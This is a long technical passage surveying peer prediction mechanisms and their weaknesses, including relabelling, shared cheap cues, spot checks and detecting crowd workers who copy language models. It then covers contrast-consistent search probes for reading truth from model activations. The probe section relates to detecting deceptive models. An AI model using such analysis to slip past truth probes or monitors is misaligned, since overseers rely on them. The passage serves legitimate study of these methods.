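Since a and b are probabilities, a − b is between −1 and 1, so no strategy can move the determinant further from zero. If A tosses a coin for half of the proofs, a is 0.75 and b is 0.25, so the determinant falls from 0.09 to 0.045. If she always gives the same answer, a equals b and the determinant falls to zero. It keeps its size only if she always answers honestly or always swaps her answers. The same argument applies to B, and to questions with more than two possible answers.

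The designer doesn't know the probabilities, so he has to estimate the determinant from the reports. Kong's method splits the questions into two groups, counts each combination of reports within each group, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. The expected payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant, so it is positive even for graders with opposite tastes. In Kong's example, two such graders produce determinants of −6 and −4, so their payment is 24.

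With four proofs, each group contains two. A group's determinant is 1 if the graders agree on both proofs, calling one correct and the other incorrect. It is −1 if each grader calls one proof correct but they disagree on both, and 0 otherwise. Honest graders expect 0.18 from each group, and so 0.18² ≈ 0.032 from the whole batch. The payment is very noisy, since they receive 1 for about 5.6% of batches, lose 1 for about 2.4% and get nothing for the rest. Aznag and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over every way of ordering the questions before the split. They prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same number of questions has a lower variance.

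### Why three questions are not enough

If a group contained only one question, three of the four cells in its table of counts would be empty and the determinant would always be zero. Kong's method therefore needs two yes-or-no questions in each group. Aznag and colleagues prove that no other method can manage with three in total, if unrelated reports must earn zero on average and garbling must never pay, whatever the joint table is. Their argument has four steps:

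1. The probability of any particular set of reports on k questions is a product of k cells from the joint table. The expected payment is therefore a polynomial in those cells, of degree at most k.
2. Unrelated reports must earn zero. The polynomial must therefore be zero whenever the determinant is, which is possible only if the determinant is one of its factors.
3. Honest graders can never expect less than zero, since one of them could then gain by answering at random. But the determinant is positive for some tables and negative for others, so it has to appear squared.
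4. The squared determinant multiplies four cells together, so k must be at least four.

With four or five yes-or-no questions, the squared determinant is the only measure that works, apart from rescaled versions of it, but with six questions there are others. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule works with three questions because it assumes that the graders' signals are positively related. If the signals were negatively related, honest graders would lose money.

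*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to questions with n possible answers, for which 2n questions are necessary and sufficient. Five-star ratings therefore need at least ten questions. If one person gives stars and the other says "yes" or "no", no fixed number of questions is enough, because the person with more options must always expect zero.

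Designers can avoid these limits if they accept protection against fewer strategies. Kong's 2026 paper also gives a four-question rule that works for any number of answers, but the rule protects only against relabelling, reports that ignore the signal, and mixtures of the two. In one example with three possible answers, merging two of them raises the expected payment from 1/12 to 1/9.

### Paying for mutual information

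These rules follow the idea behind Kong and Schoenebeck's proposal to pay for mutual information. A grader produces her report without seeing her colleague's signal, so every dishonest strategy either garbles her own signal or swaps its labels. Information monotonicity then ensures that no such strategy pays her more than honesty, whatever her colleague does. Her payment also can't rise if he garbles his reports, so neither can gain from this kind of collusion.

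Several rules are special cases. For honest graders, the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment is half the total distance between the joint table and the table for unrelated reports. Each of the four cells differs by 0.09, so the total distance is 0.36 and the payment is 0.18. Peer prediction with the logarithmic rule is connected to Shannon's mutual information. Without a report from A, the designer would forecast a 50% chance that B says "yes" and score ln 0.5, or −0.693. With an honest report from A, the average score rises to −0.627. The improvement of 0.066 equals the mutual information between the two graders.

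The designer doesn't know the joint table and has only a finite set of reports. If he computes Shannon's measure from the observed frequencies, the result is exact only with infinitely many questions, and no fixed number of questions allows an estimate that is right on average for every table. The squared determinant is a polynomial in the table's entries, so a fixed number of questions is enough to estimate it correctly on average.

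The next table compares the three measures in the running example.

| | Dasgupta–Ghosh payment | Squared determinant | Shannon's mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both are honest** | 0.18 | 0.0081 | 0.066 |
| **A tosses a coin for half of the proofs** | 0.09 | 0.0020 | 0.016 |
| **Both always say "yes"** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only A swaps "yes" and "no"** | −0.18 | 0.0081 | 0.066 |
| **Both swap "yes" and "no"** | 0.18 | 0.0081 | 0.066 |

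### When everyone swaps "yes" and "no"

None of these measures changes when both graders swap their answers. Kong's 2026 paper proves that this is unavoidable for measures that garbling can never raise. If grader A swaps "yes" and "no", the measure can't rise. Swapping them back restores her original signals, and that can't raise the measure either, so neither swap can have changed it.

Other kinds of rule have the same problem. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) considers mechanisms whose designer does not know the prior. It proves that for any non-trivial mechanism of this kind and any equilibrium in which people relabel their answers, relabelling pays at least as much as honesty in some situation.

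Suppose graders in two courses are right 80% of the time, and 60% of the proofs are correct in the first course and 40% in the second. Honest graders say "yes" to 56% of the proofs in the first course and 44% in the second. If the graders in the first course swap their answers, they also say "yes" to 44%, and their reports match those of honest graders in the second course in every other statistic too. A designer who doesn't know which course the reports came from has to pay these two groups the same. Any rule that pays honest graders more than swappers in the first course would therefore pay swappers more than honest graders in the second.

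Shnayder and colleagues think relabelling is unlikely in practice, because people would have to coordinate and would gain nothing from it. That seems right for people who understand the question. A more realistic worry is that one person misreads the scale. Her mistake costs her money under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule but not under the determinant rule. Relabelling is harder to rule out in a computer search for a probe, because nothing in the search favours a probe that labels true statements "true" over one that labels them "false".

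### Settling the labels with one bit

Liu, Wang and Chen showed that a designer can rule out relabelling with one bit of information about the prior. Their *surrogate scoring rules* use other people's reports as a stand-in for the truth and correct the payment for how often the stand-in is wrong.

Suppose the designer would like to pay a grader 1 for matching the truth and 0 otherwise, but can compare her only with a colleague who is wrong with probability e. He pays (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) for a match and −e/(1 − 2e) for a mismatch. If e is 0.2, the payments are 4/3 and −1/3. An honest grader matches her colleague on 68% of proofs, so she expects 0.68 × 4/3 − 0.32 × 1/3 = 0.8. A grader who swaps her answers expects 0.2. In the course where 60% of proofs are correct, a grader who always says "yes" expects 0.6. In each case, the grader expects the same amount as she would if the designer could check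 her reports against the truth.

The designer still has to find e. If three equally accurate graders each read many of the same proofs, he can use how often one, two or all three of them say "yes", but these figures leave two possible explanations. For example, the graders might say "yes" to 56% of proofs either because 60% of the proofs are correct and the graders are right 80% of the time, or because 40% are correct and the graders are right only 20% of the time. The designer can't tell from the reports which explanation is true, but one more bit of information, whether more than half of the proofs are correct, would settle it.

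Suppose the designer knows that more than half are correct, and the graders agree to swap "yes" and "no". He now sees 44% "yes" and concludes that the reports are wrong 80% of the time. With e at 0.8, the formula gives −1/3 for a match and 4/3 for a mismatch. A grader who reports honestly expects 0.8, while one who keeps to the agreement expects 0.2, so relabelling is no longer an equilibrium.

This does not contradict the impossibility result, which applies only to designers who know nothing about the prior. But if the bit is wrong, honest graders expect 0.2 and swappers expect 0.8. In the original running example, exactly half of the proofs are correct, so there is no such bit, and the designer would need some other outside fact, such as the correct grades for a few of the proofs. The method also has to estimate e from the reports, so its guarantees hold exactly only with infinitely many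 questions.

### What the rules assume

All these rules assume that the questions are similar and independent, meaning that before a grader reads a proof, nothing about it suggests a particular answer. If half the proofs were in algebra and half in geometry, two graders could say "yes" to all the algebra and "no" to all the geometry without reading any of them. Their answers would always match on the same proof and match about half the time on different proofs, so the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule would pay them about 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honesty. The graders do not need a common prior, however. In Kong's 2019 paper, they can disagree about how common each answer is, as long as they all regard the questions as alike.

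The rules also assume that each grader uses one strategy for every question. Shnayder and colleagues show that correlated agreement doesn't need this assumption if each grader receives the questions in a separate random order. A grader who varies her strategy then earns the same on average as one who always uses the average of those strategies. Their argument doesn't cover the determinant rule, because that rule multiplies results from different questions.

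A student who grades a whole batch of proofs at once may well let her answer on one affect her answer on another, for instance to avoid failing everyone. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) examines whether this breaks the determinant rule. If the other graders treat every question in the same way, honesty remains a best response even for a grader who sees the whole batch before answering. But two graders who see four proofs in the same order can agree to report "yes", "no", "yes", "no" without reading any of them, and they earn 1 every time. Honest graders who are never wrong earn 1/4 on average, and the honest graders in the running example earn about 0.032.

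Showing each grader the proofs in a separate random order would prevent this trick, unless the graders can recognise the proofs and agree on another order, such as alphabetical by student name. Frongillo also notes that, even without collusion, honesty is generally no longer the best strategy under the determinant rule if a grader's impression is a matter of degree and she has to round it to "yes" or "no".

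For payments to reflect accuracy, the graders' signals must also be related only through the truth. The incentives for honesty do not depend on this assumption. When it holds, the determinant for two graders is a product of separate factors. In the running example, each grader's factor is 0.6, the 80% chance of being right minus the 20% chance of being wrong. The shares of correct and incorrect proofs contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the determinant is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.09. If A were right 90% of the time, her factor would be 0.8 and the determinant would rise to 0.12.

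Kong's 2019 paper uses this property to rank graders. A and B earn the same when compared with each other, but the more accurate one earns more when compared with a third grader, so the designer can tell who is better without knowing any of the answers. However, if A and the third grader tend to miss the same mistakes, their determinant rises for a reason unrelated to accuracy, and A may outrank a better grader.

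## When agents share an easy but irrelevant cue

Graders who say "yes" to all the algebra and "no" to all the geometry can earn more than honest graders without reading any proofs. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that this is a general weakness of peer prediction. Players in Gao's earlier Halloween experiment had only one signal to report or hide, but the students in this paper, who grade each other's essays, have several. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance, while judging its argument takes much longer. If she expects her classmates to grade on a quick impression, a rule that compares her grades with theirs gives her little reason to do more.

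### A costly signal and a free one

In the paper's model, each agent can observe two signals about an object. One depends on the object's true quality and takes effort to observe. The other, called the *cheap signal*, takes no effort. In the simplest version, every agent sees the same cheap signal, which is unrelated to quality. Earlier work assumed that each agent has only one signal per question.

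Suppose that half of the proofs in the running example are typed and half are handwritten, and that both kinds are equally likely to be correct. Graders A and B could say "yes" to every typed proof and "no" to every handwritten one. As in the case of algebra and geometry, correlated agreement would pay them 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honesty. The other rules also favour the cue:

| | Both are honest | Both go by the typing |
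|---|---|---|
| **Output agreement** | 0.68 | 1 |
| **Peer prediction (logarithmic rule)** | −0.627 | −0.386 |
| **Correlated agreement** | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| **Determinant** | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| **Shannon's mutual information** | 0.066 | 0.693 |

Because the determinant rule pays by the square of the determinant, it makes the cue worth almost eight times as much as honesty.

When both graders go by the typing, neither gains by being the first to read the proofs. If A judges the proofs while B goes by the typing, A's reports are unrelated to B's, and the correlated agreement mechanism pays A nothing on average. Honest grading by both is also an equilibrium, but it pays them less than going by the typing, even if reading takes no effort.

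Under correlated agreement, graders earn more by reporting a balanced cue than by being honest if they agree on the cue more than 68% of the time. More skilled graders would not solve the problem, because even graders who are never wrong earn only 0.5 for honesty, the same as they would earn from the typing cue, and they still have to read the proofs. A shared cue can pay even more when there are more possible answers. A cue that splits essays evenly among five grades earns 0.8 by the formula that Gao and colleagues derive.

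Such cues are easy to find. Gao and colleagues note that agents could use the objects' names, or apply a fixed formula that turns each description into an effectively random answer. Students in a large class may struggle to agree on one such cue. In a later summary, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) suggest that students could still arrive at similar grades by combining several superficial features. That seems the more realistic danger, because students don't have to coordinate. The 2020 version also allows the low-effort signal to correlate with quality, as an essay's tidiness might.

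### Why the designer cannot single out the right signal

A better formula would ideally make the truthful equilibrium *Pareto dominant*, meaning that every agent does at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium. Gao and colleagues prove that no *universal* rule based only on the agents' reports can guarantee this. A universal rule works for any group of three or more agents and doesn't require the designer to know how the agents' signals are distributed.

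The running example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose that half of the proofs being graded are neat, and that each grader can judge neatness at a glance with 80% accuracy. If both graders report neatness instead of correctness, the joint table of their reports contains the same four numbers as before. Any rule that uses only the reports must pay them the same in both cases. Since judging correctness takes effort and judging neatness doesn't, both graders are better off reporting neatness. Changing the payment formula can't help, because it changes both payments equally.

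Gao and colleagues also prove a version in which observing a signal takes no effort. If a rule pays more for one signal than for another, there is some situation in which the better-paid signal is the irrelevant one. Honesty therefore pays best only if the relevant signal happens to be the better-paid one. Searching for a truth probe has a similar problem, because a model's activations can contain consistent features other than truth.

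The theorem shows that every universal rule fails in some situation, not that honesty always loses. If graders can't agree on any easy signal, honesty may well earn the highest reward. But a designer who knows nothing about the signals can't tell whether the graders have one they can agree on.

One bit of information about the prior was enough to rule out relabelling, but not a shared cue. Suppose 60% of the proofs are typed, and the designer knows that more than half of the proofs are correct. Graders who go by the typing always agree, so he concludes that they never make mistakes. The surrogate scoring rule then pays each of them 1, compared with 0.8 for honest graders.

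The theorem doesn't cover the original peer prediction rule, which requires the designer to know the prior, or the Bayesian truth serum, which requires a very large group. The truth serum offers some protection. If all graders answer based on the typing and read it perfectly, they can predict each other's answers exactly, so no answer is surprising and the information score is zero. But if each grader misreads the typing 10% of the time, the expected information score is about 0.146, higher than the 0.126 for honesty.

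### Paying for spot checks alone

Teachers can usually get a few trusted grades, for example by asking a teaching assistant to mark some of the essays. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using these *spot checks*. In both, the teacher compares a random share of the students' reports with the assistant's grades and pays for agreement. For the remaining reports, one method uses a peer prediction rule and the other pays a flat fee.

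The flat fee needs fewer spot checks than peer prediction, even though peer prediction makes some use of the unchecked reports. Suppose the assistant is always right, and the designer scores checked reports by correlated agreement with the assistant's grades. Honest graders then expect 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for each checked proof, and graders who go by the typing expect zero. Suppose also that a grader finds reading a proof as unpleasant as losing 0.03.

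With a flat fee for unchecked proofs, reading a proof raises a grader's expected pay by 0.3 times the share of proofs checked. This outweighs the effort of reading once the assistant checks more than 10% of the proofs. Honesty is then her best choice whatever the other graders do, because their reports don't affect her pay.

Now suppose the designer pays for unchecked proofs by correlated agreement. If the assistant checks a share p of the proofs, the two equilibria pay each grader:

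- honesty: 0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03
- going by the typing: 0.5(1 − p)

Honesty pays more only if p is above about 56%. The peer prediction payments weaken the incentive that the spot checks create, because they are higher for reporting the cue than for reporting the truth. If the designer multiplied every payment by ten, the flat-fee scheme would need to check only 1% of the proofs, while the mixed scheme would still need to check 52%.

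The general theorem's main condition is that, if effort were free and nobody checked anything, following the cue would be an equilibrium that pays at least as much as honesty. When this holds, spot checks with a flat fee never need more trusted grades than spot checks with peer prediction. Gao and colleagues show that rules from 12 earlier papers meet the condition when agents share a cue spread evenly over the possible answers. Their explanation is that peer prediction requires moving a whole group away from its preferred equilibrium, while spot checks require convincing only one person at a time.

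Two of the three authors had already helped build a peer-grading system on this principle, and reported that it worked well in a large class over three years. The comparison leaves out the total reward the designer gives out, which is reasonable when the rewards are course marks but less so when they are money.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, are more favourable to peer prediction. They ask what share of tasks a designer would have to check against the truth to motivate workers as cheaply as a given peer prediction rule does. In their simulations, 50 workers answered questions with four options and competed for payments based on their scores. At a moderate level of effort, correlated agreement was equivalent to checking slightly less than half of the tasks, and output agreement to checking more than 60%. The determinant rule did poorly because its scores were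 very noisy.

These results are consistent with the theorem because the simulated workers had no shared cue. When they made less effort, their answers became more random, which tends to lower scores under any rule based on agreement. Peer prediction may therefore be worthwhile when lazy workers guess at random, but harmful when they can all guess in the same way.

### Paying only for what the cue leaves out

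A designer who knows what the cue is can also pay graders only for agreement that the cue doesn't explain, as Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) propose in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*.

In their example, students judge an essay's length with 100% accuracy, its writing with 90% and its quality with 70%. Good writing and good quality go together in 80% of essays. A student who judges all three has mutual information of 0.9305 with a colleague who does the same. If she skips quality, which is the hardest to judge, the figure falls to 0.9190, so she would keep almost 99% of her pay.

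Kong and Schoenebeck therefore pay separately for the information her reports give about her colleague's judgement of quality, once his judgements of length and writing are known. The amount of information is 0.0115 if she has judged the quality herself and 0.0041 if she hasn't. The first figure is nearly three times the second, but the difference is only 0.0074. With the effort costs in the example, the cheapest workable scheme pays about 760 times as much per unit of information for quality as for writing, so a small error in estimating the information could change the payments a lot.

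The method also needs graders to report the easy signals, such as the grade an essay would get from someone who checked only the grammar. It assumes that people who make more effort or have more expertise know what others would say. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Someone who knows that the answer is Maine probably also knows that most people will say Florida.

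Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, study a case where the designer can get the easy cue without asking the agents. Companies and researchers pay crowd workers to label data, and some workers copy their answers from a language model. Two workers who copy from the same model will tend to agree, whether or not it is right. But whoever commissioned the work can also ask a language model the same questions.

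Their rule, *conditioned correlated agreement*, works as follows:

1. The designer collects a language model's answers and sorts the questions into groups by answer.
2. He applies correlated agreement within each group, so he subtracts only matches between answers to different questions from the same group.
3. He averages the results over the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

For questions with more than two answers, he works out separately for each group which answers count as a match.

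In the running example, the designer would sort the proofs into typed and handwritten. Graders who go by the typing say "yes" to every typed proof and "no" to every handwritten one. Within each group, their reports always match, whether they graded the same proof or different ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest graders still earn 0.18, because whether a proof is typed is unrelated to whether it is correct.

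The designer needs an accurate copy of the cue. Suppose the two graders follow the same cue, but the designer's version differs from theirs on 10% of the proofs. Within a group, their reports always match on the same proof and match on different proofs with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They therefore earn 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, the same as honest graders.

A cue that is too accurate causes a different problem. If a language model judged 70% of the proofs correctly and its mistakes were unrelated to the graders', conditioning on its answers would reduce the payment for honesty from 0.18 to about 0.15. If it judged 95% correctly, the payment would fall to about 0.03, because the model would also have got right most of what the honest graders agreed on.

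### Testing the conditions on crowd workers

Zhang and colleagues prove two main guarantees. The first is that no way of cheating can beat honesty by more than a small margin, but it holds only under two strict conditions. A worker's copied answer must reveal almost nothing about the truth beyond what the answer from the designer's own model reveals. Two workers' copied answers must also be almost unrelated once the truth and that model's answer are known.

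If copied answers remain related, workers can sometimes gain by combining them with their own judgement. In the paper's example, both workers put in the effort to judge the question themselves, but say "no" only when they and the language model both judge the answer to be "no". Workers seem unlikely to cheat this way, since it takes as much effort as answering honestly.

The second guarantee covers only *naive strategies*, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and guesses or copies the rest. It holds if, after conditioning, two honest answers are more closely related than either two copied answers or an honest answer and a copied one.

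Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions on two datasets. The first contained 3,459 social media comments about political news, and five workers had labelled each comment as hateful, offensive or toxic, or as none of these. The second contained 10,461 pairs of answers written by language models. Two ordinary workers and two experts had rated, on a five-point scale, which answer in each pair was better.

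The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral the same questions three times. For each model, they used one set of answers as the designer's sample and the other two as the answers of cheating workers.

The strict conditions generally did not hold. Two sets of answers from the same model remained related after conditioning on a third. They were often much more strongly related when the designer's sample came from a different model than the one the workers had copied.

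The weaker condition mostly held when the designer used the same model as the cheats. On the pairs of answers, for example, GPT-4 initially agreed with people more closely than two experts agreed with each other, but after conditioning on another set of GPT-4's answers, the human answers were more closely related to each other. The condition failed only when both workers copied GPT-4 on this dataset. On the scale of the running example, the copied answers would have earned about 0.128 and the human answers about 0.113.

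Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the scores could identify cheats. They replaced up to 20% of the workers with simulated ones who copied a language model. They also added others who guessed or nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat when the copiers used GPT-4. An uninformative score would give 0.5. The middle column shows results for a standard statistical method that estimates each worker's error rates from everyone's answers.

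| | Correlated agreement | Error-rate estimates | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful comments** | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| **Offensive comments** | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| **Toxic comments** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| **Pairs of answers** | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Conditioning made little difference for the comments but a large one for the pairs of answers. It also made the results more dependable. On the pairs, the 10th-percentile score was 0.43 for correlated agreement, which is worse than chance, and 0.77 for the conditioned rule.

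The conditioned rule wasn't always best. When the cheats copied GPT-3.5 on the pairs of answers, it scored 0.91, while the error-rate method scored 0.96. The tests also treated all the original workers as honest, although some may have cheated.

The designer doesn't need a language model's answer to every question. Answers to half of them were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of the cases tested. A designer who doesn't know which model the workers use can calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest. This worked well in a test where cheating workers chose between two models.

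*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to written reviews. The method scores a review by how much it helps a language model predict another review of the same paper. A second version counts only the improvement over a prediction based on the paper's abstract, so a reviewer gains little by paraphrasing the abstract. On reviews from a machine learning conference, both versions gave human reviews the highest average score, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's. The second version penalised the machine-written reviews more heavily.

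Zhang and colleagues tried a more geometric approach that could in principle also be applied to a model's activations. They had GPT-4 turn each review into a list of 19 numbers, then removed the part of each list that pointed in the same direction as the list for a machine-written review. They identified cheats better by comparing what was left than by comparing the full lists, although their theorems don't cover this version.

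All these methods remove only cues the designer has thought of. If workers stopped copying language models and went by the length of each comment instead, conditioning on a model's answers might barely reduce their pay. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their method may reward the wrong things if language models become much better than people at a task, because the agreement left after conditioning could then come mostly from people's shared mistakes. The five models they tested are far weaker than those crowd workers can use today, so this is already a practical concern for questions with right and wrong answers. It matters less when the designer wants to know what people themselves think.

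## Searching a model's activations for a consistent answer

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) also begins by removing a known cue. The two halves of a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", differ most obviously in their last word. Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that separates the true text from the false one without relying on that word.

### Training the probe

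The method has five steps:

1. The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair. For a task such as judging film reviews, she can use "Positive" and "Negative" instead of "Yes" and "No".
2. She runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the end of each text. Depending on the model, this gives her a list of about 1,000 to 4,000 numbers per text.
3. She averages the activations of all the "yes" texts and subtracts this average from each of them. She then does the same for the "no" texts, using their own average.
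4. She trains a linear probe on the results, adding a constant to its weighted sum to get each text's score. She trains it from ten random starting points and keeps the version with the lowest *loss*, the quantity that training tries to minimise.
5. To answer a question, she averages the probability for the "yes" text and one minus the probability for the "no" text. If the result is above 0.5, the answer is "yes".

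If the probe gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for the pair is:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for *consistency*, is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second, for *confidence*, is zero when the probe is certain that at least one of the texts is false. A few cases show why the method needs both:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
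| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could bring the consistency term to zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5, or the confidence term to zero by giving every text a probability of 0. With both terms in the loss, a probe that gives every text the same probability has a loss of at least 0.2, which it reaches at a probability of 0.4.

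However, a probe that gives 1 to every "yes" text and 0 to every "no" text has a loss of zero. It answers "yes" to every question, like the graders who call every proof correct. The method relies on the subtraction in step 3 to rule out this probe.

### What the subtraction removes

After the subtraction, the activations of the "yes" texts average zero, and so do those of the "no" texts, so the probe's average score for each group equals its constant. The probe therefore can't always answer "yes". To do so, it would have to give every "yes" text a positive score and every "no" text a negative score, which would require its constant to be both positive and negative.

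Suppose that one direction in a model's activations reflects both the last word of a text and whether the text is true. "Yes" adds 3 and "no" subtracts 3, while a true text adds 1 and a false text subtracts 1. For a correct proof, the "yes" text has a value of 4 and the "no" text −4. For an incorrect proof, the values are 2 and −2. If half of the proofs are correct, the "yes" texts average 3 and the "no" texts average −3. Subtracting each group's average from its values leaves 1 and −1 for correct proofs, and −1 and 1 for incorrect ones, so the values now depend only on whether the text is true.

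The subtraction works less well when one answer is more common. If 90% of the proofs are correct, the averages are 3.8 and −3.8. Subtracting them leaves only 0.2 and −0.2 for correct proofs, so a little noise could reverse them. If all the proofs are correct, the subtraction leaves 0 for both.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) points out this problem and tests it on two of the original datasets. Performance fell considerably once the split between answers reached 20/80 on film reviews, and 10/90 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Burns and colleagues had balanced all their datasets, which requires labels. In practice, the cases of interest may be rare. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for malicious code when almost all the available code is harmless.

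### Which direction means "true"

Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant changes each probability p to 1 − p. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then has 0.1 and 0.9, and its loss is the same. The probe can therefore separate true texts from false ones without indicating which group is true. This is the same relabelling problem that arose with the graders, and solving it again takes some other information.

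Burns and colleagues tried both signs on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy. This uses one bit of information from the correct answers. That bit gives little advantage by itself, since a probe that guessed at random on 400 questions would score about 52% instead of 50%.

They also suggested a way to tell which of the probe's two groups is "true" without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "the sun is cold" in different groups. If the groups separate true statements from false ones, the combined statement "cats are mammals and the sun is cold" must be false, so the group it falls into is the "false" one. This works only if the model can also evaluate the combined statement.

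Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used such combinations to make the method fully unsupervised. But many researchers still use labels to choose the sign. Canavan and colleagues choose whichever sign performs better. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false output from language models, includes a version of CCS that uses labels only for this step.

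### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all much weaker than today's, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging reviews, identifying the topics of articles, choosing the more plausible ending to a story and answering common-sense questions. They used 1,000 questions from most datasets, 60% for training and 40% for testing.

They compared CCS with *zero-shot prompting*, which means asking the model a question without examples and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. They improved this baseline by adjusting the threshold so that the model gave each answer half the time. They also trained a probe on correct answers to estimate the highest accuracy a probe could reach. The table shows the average accuracy in percent. It leaves out the sixth model, T0, whose developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The third column shows a simpler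 method, described below.

| | Prompting | CCS | Principal component | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RoBERTa** | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| **DeBERTa** | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| **GPT-J** | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| **T5** | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| **UnifiedQA** | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| **Average** | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS beat prompting by 4 points on average, but by only about 2 points when T5 is excluded. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. CCS remained more than 12 points below the probe trained with labels, so the activations held a good deal of information that it missed.

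The probe might only have been reading the answer the model was about to give. To test this, Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and put "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, where the final output should contain little information about the answer. On Amazon reviews, they got 71.6% accuracy from the model's output and 93.7% from CCS. A probe trained on Amazon reviews also averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so what it learned wasn't just peculiar to reviews.

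They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon. This reduced UnifiedQA's accuracy when prompted from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it first appears. The misleading answers mostly did not reduce the other models' accuracy, and starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect, so the extra text itself may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. CCS also held up on the activations of UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on those of its decoder, which writes the answer. Burns and colleagues did not test any models that were actively lying.

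### A simpler method does almost as well

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. After the subtraction in step 3, Burns and colleagues applied PCA to the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair. PCA reached an average accuracy of 70.1%, about one point below CCS.

In the proof example, the difference between the two halves is 2 for a correct proof and −2 for an incorrect one. Anything the halves share, such as the proof's topic, cancels out. Most of the method's success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs and the subtraction, not from the loss.

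PCA also rewards something close to consistency and confidence. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the positions of the two texts along some direction, the variance of their difference is:

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻)

The first two terms are large when the texts are far from the centre, which is similar to confidence. The last term raises the total when the two halves tend to be on opposite sides, which is similar to consistency.

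The two methods can still give very different results. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tried both on Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, using its activations at the full stop after each statement. On statements about which country a city is in, CCS typically reached 98% accuracy and PCA only 51%. The direction with the second-highest variance was 97% accurate, so the model did represent the truth, but something else varied more.

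### Random probes and twenty good directions

Fabien Roger re-examined CCS in a 2023 post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, which supported one of the original claims.

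CCS also looked less special because untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets, once Roger had chosen the better sign. Beating 50% on these datasets is therefore not hard, and Roger recommends comparing new methods with random probes rather than with 50%.

He also ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. The drop was especially small for UnifiedQA, where accuracy went from 92% to 91% after the first direction was ruled out. A search for the model's beliefs therefore has at least 20 candidate directions, and many combinations of them work too.

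These directions appear to capture some of the same information. When Roger removed the single direction that connects the average true text to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%.

The probes were often much less consistent than one would expect from their accuracy. On new questions, their loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss a probe would get by giving 0.4 to every text. For example, a probe might give 0.99 to the "yes" text and 0.9 to the "no" text. Its loss would be about 1.6, but step 5 would still produce (0.99 + 0.1)/2 = 0.545, so the answer would be "yes". If "yes" is right, this counts as a correct answer even though the probe treated both texts as true.

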